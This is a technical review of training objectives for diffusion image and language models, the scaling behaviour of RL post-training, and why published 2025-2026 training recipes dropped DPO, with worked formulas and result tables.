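The simplified loss sets every w_t to 1, which greatly changes how much errors at different steps count. In one setting that Ho and colleagues used, with 1,000 steps and σ_t² = b_t, the exact bound weights an error at step 2, where the image is almost clean, about 50 times as heavily as the same error at step 500.

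On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, training on the exact bound gave an FID of 13.51, while the simplified loss gave 3.17. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. The exact bound gave slightly better likelihoods, at 3.70 bits per colour value compared with 3.75. Ho and colleagues found that most of those bits described details too fine for people to see, so likelihood was a poor match for image quality.

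### The simplified loss and its successors

Kingma and Gao (2023) showed in *Understanding Diffusion Objectives as the ELBO with Simple Data Augmentation* that the simplified loss, its common alternatives and the bound all average the same noise-prediction error over noise levels, but with different weights. If the weights are measured relative to the exact bound, the bound has a weight of 1 at every noise level.

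Their main theorem covers weights that never fall as noise increases. Such a weighting is a sum of simpler weightings, each of which counts every noise level above some threshold equally. Each simpler weighting gives the ELBO for images that already have the threshold amount of noise. The loss is therefore an average of ELBOs for images with varying amounts of added noise.

The most popular loss in 2023, noise prediction with a cosine noise schedule, does not meet this condition, because its weight peaks at medium noise and then falls. Some of the ELBOs therefore have negative weight, so the loss is no longer an average of bounds. When Kingma and Gao replaced this weighting with ones that met the condition, the best of them improved FID on 64 × 64 ImageNet from 1.85 to 1.68. Adjusting another popular weighting to meet the condition left FID unchanged at 1.43.

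Large image models have since moved to flow matching. In its usual form, a noisy image is x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · ε, with t running from 0 to 1, and the network predicts the velocity ε − x_0. The velocity therefore equals (ε − x_t)/(1 − t). Since the network takes x_t as input, predicting velocity is equivalent to predicting noise, with the squared error multiplied by 1/(1 − t)². Relative to the exact bound, the weight is proportional to t/(1 − t), which rises with t, so flow matching meets Kingma and Gao's condition.

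*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) calls flow matching the dominant choice in recent image and video models. The older loss remains common elsewhere. *Spatio-temporal Latent Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Reduced-order Modeling* (2026), a paper on simulating physical systems, describes it as widely used.

### Diffusion-DPO

Wallace and others adapted DPO to image models in 2023. Diffusion-DPO needs several approximations that DPO does not:

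- DPO compares the probabilities of finished outputs. Diffusion-DPO compares the probabilities of whole denoising paths, as *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains. The KL penalty then applies to paths too, which makes it at least as large as a penalty on finished images.
- It is hard to sample the paths by which the model would have produced a given image. Diffusion-DPO instead adds noise to the finished image with the fixed noising process.
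- A path's log-probability is a sum over all the steps, and DPO's loss applies −log σ to that sum. Diffusion-DPO applies −log σ to one random step at a time, which requires far less computation. By Jensen's inequality, the average of these losses can only be higher than the loss for the full path.

Let e_θ(x) be the policy's squared error in predicting the noise added to image x, and e_ref(x) the reference model's. With x_w as the preferred image and x_l as the rejected one, the loss that *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives is

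−log σ( −βTω · [ ( e_θ(x_w) − e_ref(x_w) ) − ( e_θ(x_l) − e_ref(x_l) ) ] )

where ω is a weight that depends on the noise level. Training lowers the policy's error on the preferred image relative to its error on the rejected one. Each error stands in for a bound on a log-probability, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a bound on anything. The loss is accurate only if the gaps between the bounds and the true values are similar enough to cancel.

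*Diffusion-SDPO* (2025) used five automatic scorers to compare the image model SDXL before and after Diffusion-DPO. The trained version won 54% of comparisons on average, ranging from 48% under PickScore to 63% under HPS v2, both of which predict human preferences. Adding a safeguard that stabilizes training on the preferred image raised the average to 58%. Plain Diffusion-DPO may therefore suffer from something like the likelihood displacement seen in language models.

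### Online training of image models

Online methods can avoid the bound by treating each denoising step as an action, much as GRPO treats each token. The probability of a whole image is intractable, but each step is a Gaussian whose probability is easy to compute.

Flow-matching models normally follow a fixed path from a given starting noise to an image, so Flow-GRPO has to add fresh noise at every step. It also corrects the velocity so that the distribution of images at each noise level stays the same. The distributions match exactly only when the steps are infinitely small, but Liu and colleagues used 10 steps in training, compared with 40 in testing. The 10-step images had visible flaws, but training ran more than four times faster and reached the same reward, presumably because GRPO depends only on which images in a group are better.

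Flow-GRPO raised the accuracy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a model with 2.5 billion parameters, from 63% to 95% on GenEval, which checks that images contain the right objects, counts, colours and positions. GPT-4o scored 84%. The model learned to draw two to four copies of an object, and its accuracy at drawing five or six also rose, from 13% to 48%. In the same setting, Flow-GRPO beat offline and online DPO by a wide margin, and online DPO beat offline DPO, as it had with language models.

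The KL penalty helped preserve image quality and diversity. Runs with and without it both reached 95% on GenEval, but an automatic measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without the penalty and only to 4.01 with it. With PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty made images for the same prompt nearly identical. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty is not equivalent to stopping training early, although it was in some earlier experiments with language models.

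Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, dispensed with probabilities altogether. Their method samples images from a recent version of the model, gives each a score r between 0 and 1 relative to others for the same prompt, adds noise to the finished images and trains with a modified flow-matching loss. In its simplest form, the loss is

r · ‖v_θ − v‖² + (1 − r) · ‖(2v_old − v_θ) − v‖²

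where v is the true velocity, v_old is the older model's prediction and v_θ is the new one. For bad images, the loss fits the mirror image of the new prediction, reflected about the old one. Suppose v_old is 0 for some noisy image, which is equally likely to have come from a good image with velocity 1 or a bad one with velocity −1. The good image pulls v_θ towards 1. The bad one pulls −v_θ towards −1, which also moves v_θ towards 1.

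The table shows results for the same base model. Flow-GRPO used guidance, a standard technique that combines predictions made with and without the prompt, but DiffusionNFT did not.

| Model | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no guidance | 0.24 | 0.12 | 20.51 |
| Base model with guidance | 0.63 | 0.59 | 22.34 |
| Flow-GRPO trained on GenEval | 0.95 | 0.66 | 22.51 |
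| Flow-GRPO trained on text rendering | 0.66 | 0.92 | 22.41 |
| Flow-GRPO trained on PickScore | 0.54 | 0.68 | 23.50 |
| DiffusionNFT trained on five rewards | 0.94 | 0.91 | 23.80 |

When both methods trained on a single reward, DiffusionNFT was between 3 and 25 times faster. Zheng and colleagues found that rewards collapsed almost immediately when they left out the term for bad images, whereas language models can learn quite well from good responses alone.

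Researchers still used GRPO for images after DiffusionNFT. *OP-GRPO* (2026) adapts Flow-GRPO to reuse older samples, and *Optimizing Stochastic Policy Geometry for Few-Step Flow Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies GRPO to models that generate an image in a few steps. *MeanFlowNFT* (2026) extends DiffusionNFT to models that predict an average velocity over a longer interval. Robotics-style reinforcement learning also still uses a loss-based stand-in for probability. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes FPO, which computes PPO's probability ratio from flow-matching losses.

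### Noisy bounds in diffusion language models

Some language models also work by diffusion. They start with a response made up entirely of blanks and fill in several tokens at a time. In training, masking replaces noise: a random share t of the tokens is hidden, and the network predicts them from the rest. The ELBO for a response y is

E[ (1/t) · Σ log p(y_i | visible tokens) ] ≤ log π(y|x)

where the sum covers the hidden tokens and the average covers random values of t and random choices of which tokens to hide.

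*LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the log-probabilities in DPO's loss with these ELBOs, but estimates of the ELBO are very noisy. Suppose a response has 100 tokens. With 10 hidden, the network has plenty of context and gives each hidden token a log-probability of −0.2, which scales up to −20 for the whole response. With 90 hidden, each gets −2, and the estimate is −200. DPO subtracts the reference model's estimate from the policy's, and if the two use different masks, the noise can easily be larger than the real difference.

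The noise also biases the loss, because −log σ is curved. If the true gap between the two responses' implicit rewards is 0, the loss should be 0.69, but if the estimated gap is +4 half the time and −4 the other half, the average loss is 2.02.

To reduce the variance of their ELBO estimates, Zhu and colleagues averaged eight random draws for each estimate, used a different masking level for each draw, and used the same masks for the policy and the reference model. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter LLaDA on 350,000 preference pairs. Its score rose from 78.6% to 83.3% on school mathematics (GSM8K) and from 62.2% to 66.2% on instruction following (IFEval). Using eight draws took about eight times as much training compute, but still less than 0.5% of the compute used for pretraining. Some of the training responses came from stronger models, so lower variance isn't the only reason for these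 gains.

Their tests of each change give a clearer picture of the effect of variance:

| Draws per ELBO | Variance of reward gap | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | HumanEval (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 50.6 |
| 4 at one masking level | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 48.2 |
| 4 at different levels | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 51.2 |
| 8 at different levels | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 52.4 |
| 4 at different levels, separate masks for the reference | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 47.0 |

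Using separate masks raised the reward gap's variance about 1,000-fold but lowered the GSM8K score by less than a point. The gradient's variance only quadrupled, probably because the weight DPO gives each pair can't exceed 1, however extreme the estimate. The gradient's variance tracks the GSM8K scores better than the reward gap's variance does, which makes sense because the gradient determines the updates.

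### Lowering the bound on a bad response

Wang, Rashidinejad and colleagues (2025) point out in *SPG* that raising the ELBO of a good response is sound, but lowering the ELBO of a bad one doesn't guarantee that its likelihood falls.

A response's ELBO can fall even as its true probability rises. When a model fills in a two-token response one token at a time in random order, the response's true probability is the average of its probabilities under the two orders. The ELBO is the average of the logarithms of those probabilities. If both probabilities start at 0.1, the ELBO equals the true log-probability, −2.30. If training then lowers one to 0.0001 and raises the other to 0.25, the ELBO falls to −5.30, but the true probability rises to 0.125.

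Zhu and colleagues argue that the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood is negligible in a well-trained model. This is plausible at the start of alignment, because a well-trained model should give a response similar probabilities whichever order it generates the tokens in. But training that lowers the ELBO of a bad response can do so by making these probabilities differ more between orders, which widens the gap.

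SPG (sandwiched policy gradient) raises the ELBO of good responses and lowers an upper bound on the log-probability of bad ones. The upper bound includes a constant that does not affect the gradient, so training can ignore it. For a 256-token response masked evenly over 1,000 steps, Wang and colleagues' formula makes this constant about 450,000 nats at its tightest setting. A log-probability can never exceed zero, so an upper bound this high gives no information about the true value. Lowering the bound somewhat does not guarantee that the true probability falls, so the case for SPG rests on experiments.

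Estimates of the upper bound are also biased when they use few samples, so in practice SPG mixes the upper bound with the ELBO for bad responses, which can reduce the gradient's variance. SPG beat the best earlier methods by 3.6 points on GSM8K, 18.4 on Countdown (an arithmetic puzzle) and 27.0 on Sudoku. Part of the gain may come from another change, which made the masked responses used in training resemble the partly filled responses that occur during generation.

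*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* attributes the problem to a different step, the splitting of the ELBO into one term per token. Earlier methods used these terms as if they were GRPO's token probabilities, but only their sum is a bound. The paper's method, ESPO, uses GSPO's length-normalised ratio for the whole response, with ELBOs in place of log-probabilities. Without the division by length, the ratios were too extreme for the method to be usable. On Sudoku, the token-level ELBO version worked at first and then collapsed, while the whole-response version learned steadily. A less accurate approximation, which predicts each token independently of the others, failed at both the token and response levels.

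With LLaDA 8B, ESPO raised average accuracy from 15.7% to 86.0% on Sudoku and from 18.7% to 81.0% on Countdown. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 23.1% and 48.3%, but the comparison did not include SPG. Gains in mathematics were much smaller. Accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.0% on GSM8K and from 37.0% to 39.5% on the harder MATH benchmark. ESPO still lowers a lower bound for bad responses, although clipping limits how much it gains from doing so in each round of updates. The problem that Wang and colleagues identified is real in theory, but these results suggest that it doesn't always hurt performance much.

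### Tightness and variance

Researchers stopped training image models on the exact bound but kept its noise-prediction errors, with different weights. Kingma and Gao showed that, with the weights fixed, changing the training noise schedule affects the variance of the loss estimates but not the loss itself. A schedule designed to reduce variance made training faster but left FID about the same, at 1.70 compared with 1.68. Changing the weights had a larger effect on image quality, so low variance does not explain why the reweighted loss replaced the exact bound.

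Tightness explains even less, since the tightest version of the loss produced the worst images in Ho and colleagues' comparison. Zheng and colleagues also tried multiplying DiffusionNFT's flow-matching loss by 1 − t, which changes its weight relative to the exact bound from t/(1 − t) to t. The new weight is closer to uniform, so the loss is closer to the exact bound, but training collapsed.

For language models, variance has mattered more, because every update depends on noisy estimates of whole-response probabilities. Accuracy still matters somewhat, since the crude token-by-token approximation failed on Sudoku, and Wang and colleagues found that a looser upper bound performed worse even though its estimates were unbiased. But most of the successful methods that use the ELBO itself made it less noisy or applied it to the right unit, without making it tighter.

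*LLaDA2.1* (2026) attributes the small scale of earlier reinforcement learning on diffusion language models to high variance and heavy computation. Its method keeps the ELBO but computes it for blocks of tokens in parallel, which makes training orders of magnitude faster and allows much longer contexts.

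## Tests of whether rankings hold as scale grows, 2025 to 2026

Most comparisons of alignment methods use one model size and one length of training, so they can't show whether the best method would still be best with a model ten times larger or training ten times longer. From late 2025, several groups varied scale to test this. The study that used the most compute lengthened training on a model of fixed size, while another used much less compute to compare many methods on models of four sizes.

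### A curve for reinforcement learning compute

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing ways to train reasoning models, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model learning mathematics. Every 100 steps, they measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted a sigmoid (S-shaped) curve to the results:

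R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours of training, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the curve approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. B controls how steeply the curve rises. Tripling compute from C_mid takes the model from 50% to 75% of its total gain if B is 1, and to 90% if B is 2.

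A method with a low C_mid and a low A will look best in a short experiment and lose in a long one. Two of the fitted curves show how this happens. They come from the same recipe with different limits on response length. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, the fit gave A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. With 32,000 tokens, it gave A = 0.645, B = 1.89 and C_mid = 11,272. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.30 (an assumed figure), the curves give these pass rates:

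| GPU-hours | 14,000-token limit | 32,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves cross at about 34,000 GPU-hours. A developer with 16,000 GPU-hours should choose the shorter limit, and one with 100,000 should choose the longer limit, even though it is far behind for the first third of the run.

### Choices that moved the ceiling

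Khatri and colleagues started from a version of GRPO with no KL penalty and changed one part at a time, usually in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. Numerical precision had one of the largest effects. Large training systems use separate programs to generate responses and update the model, and the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. This distorts the ratio GRPO uses to correct for outdated samples. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision reduced the mismatch and raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

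The type of loss also changed the ceiling, A. DAPO clips each token's ratio, as GRPO does. Replacing its loss with GSPO, which clips one ratio for the whole response, or CISPO, which caps a token's weight instead of dropping the token, raised A by a large margin. CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training.

Results were similar whether advantages were normalised by the standard deviation of the prompt's rewards, by that of the whole batch, or not at all. GRPO uses the first option, so the bias that Liu and colleagues had found in that option apparently did little harm in this setting.

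Larger batches, a longer response limit and a larger model raised the ceiling, A, more reliably than changes to the loss did. Increasing the batch size from 768 to 2,048 raised A from 0.610 to 0.645, and so did the longer response limit. Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, had a ceiling of 0.710 and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute.

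Khatri and colleagues then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and reversed them one at a time, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time the ceiling, A, differed by at most about 0.02 between versions, roughly as much as it varied between three identical runs. Going back to DAPO's loss slowed training, lowering B from 2.01 to 1.77, but the model still approached nearly the same ceiling.

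The two rounds of tests are compatible if the higher precision and the new loss partly fix the same problem. The original baseline had neither, whereas in the second round each version that lacked one still had the other. So whether CISPO raises the ceiling depends on the rest of the recipe.

CISPO was also easier to tune. Changing the upper clipping limit in DAPO's loss changed the performance ceiling, while CISPO gave similar results with caps of 4, 5 and 8. GSPO needed limits about ten times looser than those in Alibaba's paper, and some GSPO runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for Scout. By contrast, Alibaba had reported that GRPO collapsed irreversibly on large models while GSPO stayed stable. Khatri and colleagues checked their GSPO code and found no bug, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

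### How far the curves extrapolate

Khatri and colleagues tested the sigmoid curve by fitting it to the early part of a run and comparing its predictions with the rest. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the 8-billion-parameter model's progress to 100,000. On Scout, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted progress to 45,000. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse. When fitted to the 100,000-hour run between 1,500 and 50,000 hours, it predicted a ceiling of 1.0, while the sigmoid predicted 0.645 and the model levelled off near 0.65.

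These successes all come from stable runs. The original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were hitting the length limit. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's GRPO became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours. A smooth curve fitted before a run becomes unstable does not predict the instability. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and runs with small batches kept improving on them while stalling on other benchmarks.

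Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, an October 2026 study, tested extrapolation on benchmarks that differed from the training data. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code. They fitted the sigmoid and a simpler log-linear law to the first 200 steps:

R = R₀ + b · log(C/C_ref)

Here b is the gain in pass rate per unit of log compute, and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. The log-linear law has no ceiling. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which studies models trained first on human chess games and then with reinforcement learning, also uses this form.

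Up to step 200, the log-linear and sigmoid laws were often almost indistinguishable. Cheng and colleagues then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The mathematics run followed the log-linear law more closely, but the run with added code levelled off on several benchmarks, as the sigmoid law had predicted. Predictions were good for mathematics and average scores but less reliable for coding and planning.

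The fitted ceilings were sometimes meaningless. For the mathematics run on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the fit gave a ceiling (A) of 100%, the highest value allowed, and a C_mid of more than a million GPU-hours, when the model was scoring about 35%. For the run with added code, the fitted ceiling on the same test was 48.5% with compute measured in GPU-hours and 38.0% with compute measured in training steps.

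Plotted against log C, the sigmoid has a slope of B · (A − R₀)/4 at its midpoint. Halving the total gain, A − R₀, and doubling B leaves that slope unchanged, so a short, nearly straight stretch of data can fit many different ceilings. Only the bend near the top distinguishes these ceilings, and a short run may never reach it.

Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from a simplified model in which training shifts probability between existing reasoning strategies. In this derivation, each law is an approximation over a limited range of compute, and the error grows roughly with the square of the range's width. The theory therefore supports short extrapolations but doesn't guarantee that a distant ceiling is real. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* sensibly uses fitted ceilings as an additional measure, not a substitute for long runs.

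### Changing the size of the model

All of these fits hold the model fixed. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, varied its size instead, training Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on mathematics with GRPO. They found that the logarithm of the failure rate fell in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rose:

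log(1 − R) = −k(N) · log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

N is the number of parameters, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) is the rate of learning. The rate rises with model size but flattens towards K_max, and gains were already shrinking beyond 32 billion parameters. Fits to the models with up to 32 billion parameters closely predicted the 72-billion-parameter model's rate of learning. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

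Taken literally, this law has no ceiling below 100%, the same flaw the power law had in the 100,000-hour run. The largest Qwen model reached only about 59%, so the data probably didn't extend far enough to expose the problem. Tan and colleagues also tested only GRPO. Their results suggest that its learning curve changes predictably with model size, but don't show whether another method would overtake it.

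Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, addressed that question directly with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. The methods shared the same code, and the preference data came from the models' own answers to GSM8K's training problems. The whole project took about 235 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of what Khatri and colleagues used. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K's test problems, in percent:

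| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| Imitation of correct solutions | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run |

SimPO, the DPO variant with no reference policy, was the worst of these methods at 1.5 billion parameters and the best at 7 billion. Imitation went from the best offline method to the worst. Li concludes that rankings on small models do not predict rankings on larger ones.

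Answer formatting accounts for much of SimPO's rise. The scores in the table count an answer only if it appears in the expected format, which is why the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7%. Under a more flexible rule for finding the answer, it scored 62.9%. At 7 billion parameters, the flexible rule gives this order:

| Method at 7B | Strict format | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
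| IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| Imitation | 76.4 | 80.3 |

SimPO drops from first to fourth. Its flexible score is lower than its strict one, perhaps because the flexible rule sometimes picks up a later number when a response continues past its answer, so neither measure is perfect. But part of the reversal remains under the flexible rule, with imitation falling from first of these five methods at 1.5 billion parameters to last at 7 billion, and DPO rising from fourth to first.

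SimPO's poor start may also come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, with a target margin of 0.5 for SimPO. Because SimPO multiplies β by the average log-probability per token, the chosen response meets that margin only if its average is 5 nats higher than the rejected response's, which makes its tokens about 148 times as likely on average. No realistic pair comes close, so the loss pushes almost equally hard on every pair, however well the model already ranks it.

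The 7-billion-parameter runs also differed from the others in using low-rank adapters (LoRA), which freeze the model's weights and train small added matrices. Full training did not fit on the available hardware. To check whether LoRA caused the reversal, Li trained the 3-billion-parameter model both ways. SimPO scored 6.9% with each, and imitation and DPO changed by less than 2 points. This makes LoRA an unlikely explanation, but it can't rule out an effect that appears only in the larger model.

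Online reinforcement learning needed two GPUs per run, and Li did not test it above 1.5 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show whether GRPO's lead would have lasted. Two other online methods did badly at that size, with GSPO scoring 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%. CISPO's low score probably had more to do with its clipping range than with the method, so it may not contradict the 400,000-hour study. Li limited CISPO's ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, far tighter than the caps of 4 to 8 that worked in that study, and the clipping affected 73% to 85% of the data.

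The ranking held in at least one other case. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) compared GRPO, DPO and imitation on questions about cause and effect, using reasoning models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. GRPO came first at both sizes.

### Twenty versions of DPO and the GAN precedent

Li also trained 20 versions of DPO, including the original, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each. Because some of the 19 comparisons with the original were likely to look significant by chance, Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving about 0.26%. By this standard, no variant was significantly better than the original, and only SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points.

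The test could easily miss a useful improvement, so its result doesn't show that the variants are equally good. ORPO averaged 53.9% and plain DPO 49.8%, but even that 4.1-point gap missed the corrected threshold. Li also found a bug that gave different runs the same data order. For 12 of the 20 versions, all five runs ended with identical training loss, so it is doubtful that those runs were independent. After fixing the bug, Li reran five of the main methods at 1.5 billion parameters and got the same ranking.

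The differences nearly vanished on other tests. At 1.5 billion parameters, five methods spanned 19.3 points on GSM8K but only 0.54 on the harder MATH benchmark, which none of the models had trained on. With 5,000 problems and accuracy near 27%, each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the gap is too small to rank the methods. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the trained models spanned 0.47 points. Apparently the methods differed in how well they taught GSM8K and its answer format, and little of this training carried over to other tasks.

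Li compares these results with earlier work on generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates images and another tries to tell them from real ones. By 2017, researchers had proposed many new losses for GANs, often with evidence that they beat earlier ones. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) tested seven losses with the same network design on four image datasets, trying up to 100 combinations of settings for each. With enough tuning, most reached similar scores, and none consistently beat a loss from the original GAN paper. A weaker loss could outperform a better one if it got much more tuning.

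The parallel is a good reason to distrust small gains reported by a method's inventors. But Lucic and colleagues tuned every loss, while Li used default settings for the DPO variants, so the GAN result is stronger evidence that the choice of loss matters little. The word "consistently" is still an important qualification of that result, because on a dataset of celebrity faces the best loss had an average FID of 30.0 and the original 55.0 (lower is better). Lucic and colleagues also warned that harder datasets might require much larger networks, which could widen the differences between losses.

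### Models a hundred times larger

The ranking in Li's study changed between 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, a less than fivefold increase. There is therefore no good basis for extending any of the study's rankings, including the one at 7 billion, to a model 100 times larger than its largest. Such a model would have 700 billion parameters, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1.

In some settings, scaling laws can predict performance accurately over a hundredfold range of compute. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small game-playing agents with one actor-critic algorithm. They first checked their predictions at ten times the compute used for fitting, then used the laws to plan a run with another large increase in compute. The run performed as forecast and set a record on the game Craftax.

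Average reward did not extrapolate well, so Zheng and colleagues compared agents on the same game levels and converted the wins into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model. The ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of compute. However, the best model size in Craftax did not always grow with compute, and they argue against expecting scaling laws in every environment.

Their results also show why using the same settings at every scale is risky. According to their fits, training with 100 times more compute requires batches about six times larger in the game Starpilot and three times larger in Craftax. If two alignment methods need different adjustments as they grow, an experiment with fixed settings may show a change in ranking that retuning would remove.

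A better test would fit curves for rival methods at several model sizes, retune each method at every size, and check the forecast with one much larger run. None of these studies does all of this. The closest is a small experiment by Khatri and colleagues with the 32-bit final layer. Removing the layer from ScaleRL made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, but keeping it improved training on Scout, the larger model. A developer who tested only the smaller model could reasonably have left it out.

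## What the large training recipes of 2025 and 2026 dropped and kept

Meta, Nvidia and Ai2 used DPO on large models in 2024, but by mid-2026 almost no published recipe for a leading model included it. Its mathematics has stayed in use longer. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built an online algorithm on the same closed-form policy, and several developers now combine specialist models with a method that uses DPO's identity in the opposite direction.

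### DPO's disappearance from published recipes

In mid-2026, Nathan Lambert and Finbarr Timbers, who had both worked on Ai2's Olmo 3, compared recent technical reports for Interconnects. The table is based on their summaries. In the table, a specialist is a version of the model that developers train with reinforcement learning on one domain, such as code.

| Model | Published | Stages after pretraining | DPO |
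|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | Late 2025 | Imitation, DPO, RLVR | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Six specialists, imitation of their outputs, one mixed GRPO run | No |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (Xiaomi) | January 2026 | Imitation, about six specialists, on-policy distillation | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Imitation, joint reinforcement learning on text and images | No |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general use | No |
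| DeepSeek-V4 | April 2026 | More than ten specialists, on-policy distillation | No |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | June 2026 | Three specialists, imitation of their outputs, more reinforcement learning | No |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | June 2026 | Imitation, RLVR, two rounds of on-policy distillation | No |

Nvidia had used DPO for its smaller Nemotron models, according to Lambert. Timbers says that after DeepSeek-R1, nearly every leading developer except Ai2 moved preferences into the reinforcement learning reward.

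In the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model judges its own responses to open-ended prompts by comparing them in pairs against written rubrics, and the ranking supplies the reward. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes "generative reward models", which are language models that grade responses in detail. Moonshot gives them several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't easily exploit any one of them. Both recipes still optimise for preferences, but they use fresh samples and a separate judging step, which DPO had removed.

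### Delta learning in Olmo 3

Olmo 3 kept DPO but changed where the preferences come from. A larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt. The larger model's response becomes the chosen one and the smaller model's the rejected one, so nobody has to label the pair. This is called delta learning, after the difference between the two responses. The chosen response has to be better than the rejected one in a consistent way, but it doesn't have to be excellent.

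The DPO loss gives this procedure an exact target. Let p_L(y) be the probability that the larger model writes response y, and p_S(y) the probability that the smaller one does. Given a pair of responses a and b, the odds that a came from the larger model are

( p_L(a) / p_S(a) ) ÷ ( p_L(b) / p_S(b) )

These are the Bradley–Terry odds for a reward of log(p_L/p_S). Putting that reward into the closed form gives the policy that minimises the loss:

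π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · ( p_L(y|x) / p_S(y|x) )^(1/β)

Suppose 20% of the smaller model's responses contain an arithmetic slip, compared with 10% of both the larger model's and the policy's. At β = 1, training halves the weight of responses with a slip and multiplies the weight of the others by 1.125. The policy's error rate falls to 4.7%, whereas imitating the larger model would have left it at 10%. This may be why contrasting responses helped Zephyr in 2023, while copying the best ones made it worse.

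Timbers compares delta learning to guidance in image models, which sometimes uses the difference between a later and an earlier checkpoint of one model. The formula supports the comparison because it adds a multiple of log p_L − log p_S to the policy's log-probabilities. This also means that if the larger model merely writes longer answers, training exaggerates the length too, and by a lot when β is small.

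### Explanations for DPO's decline

Lambert's main explanation is that better recipes leave DPO less to fix. Ai2 took much of Olmo 3's imitation data from Qwen and DeepSeek models, whose responses were quite unlike what Olmo's base model would have written. Imitating them left minor flaws, which DPO reduced. If a company instead generates imitation data with its own models trained with reinforcement learning, the data is closer to what its base model would write, so DPO helps less.

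Lambert also thinks that recipes centred on large-scale reinforcement learning leave more room for later improvement. Ai2 instead added reasoning to its existing three stages, which was easier than rebuilding the recipe. But he doubts that the DeepSeek approach would have helped models as small as Olmo 3. A much more complicated process would also have strained Ai2's organisation, whereas a large company can give each specialist to a different team.

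Online training usually beat DPO in the 2024 comparisons, with the widest gap on hard programming problems, which makes the ceiling explanation plausible. But those experiments used much smaller models. Running a 2026 recipe with and without a DPO stage would settle the question, though Lambert and Timbers mention no such test.

Timbers suspects that some of the change is fashion. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super with three rounds of RLVR, a round of reinforcement learning on software engineering, and then a traditional RLHF stage. RLHF had also fallen out of fashion, yet Timbers describes the gains from that stage as "pretty massive". This is good evidence that training on preferences still helps after training on verifiable rewards, but weaker evidence for DPO, since RLHF trains online with a separate reward model.

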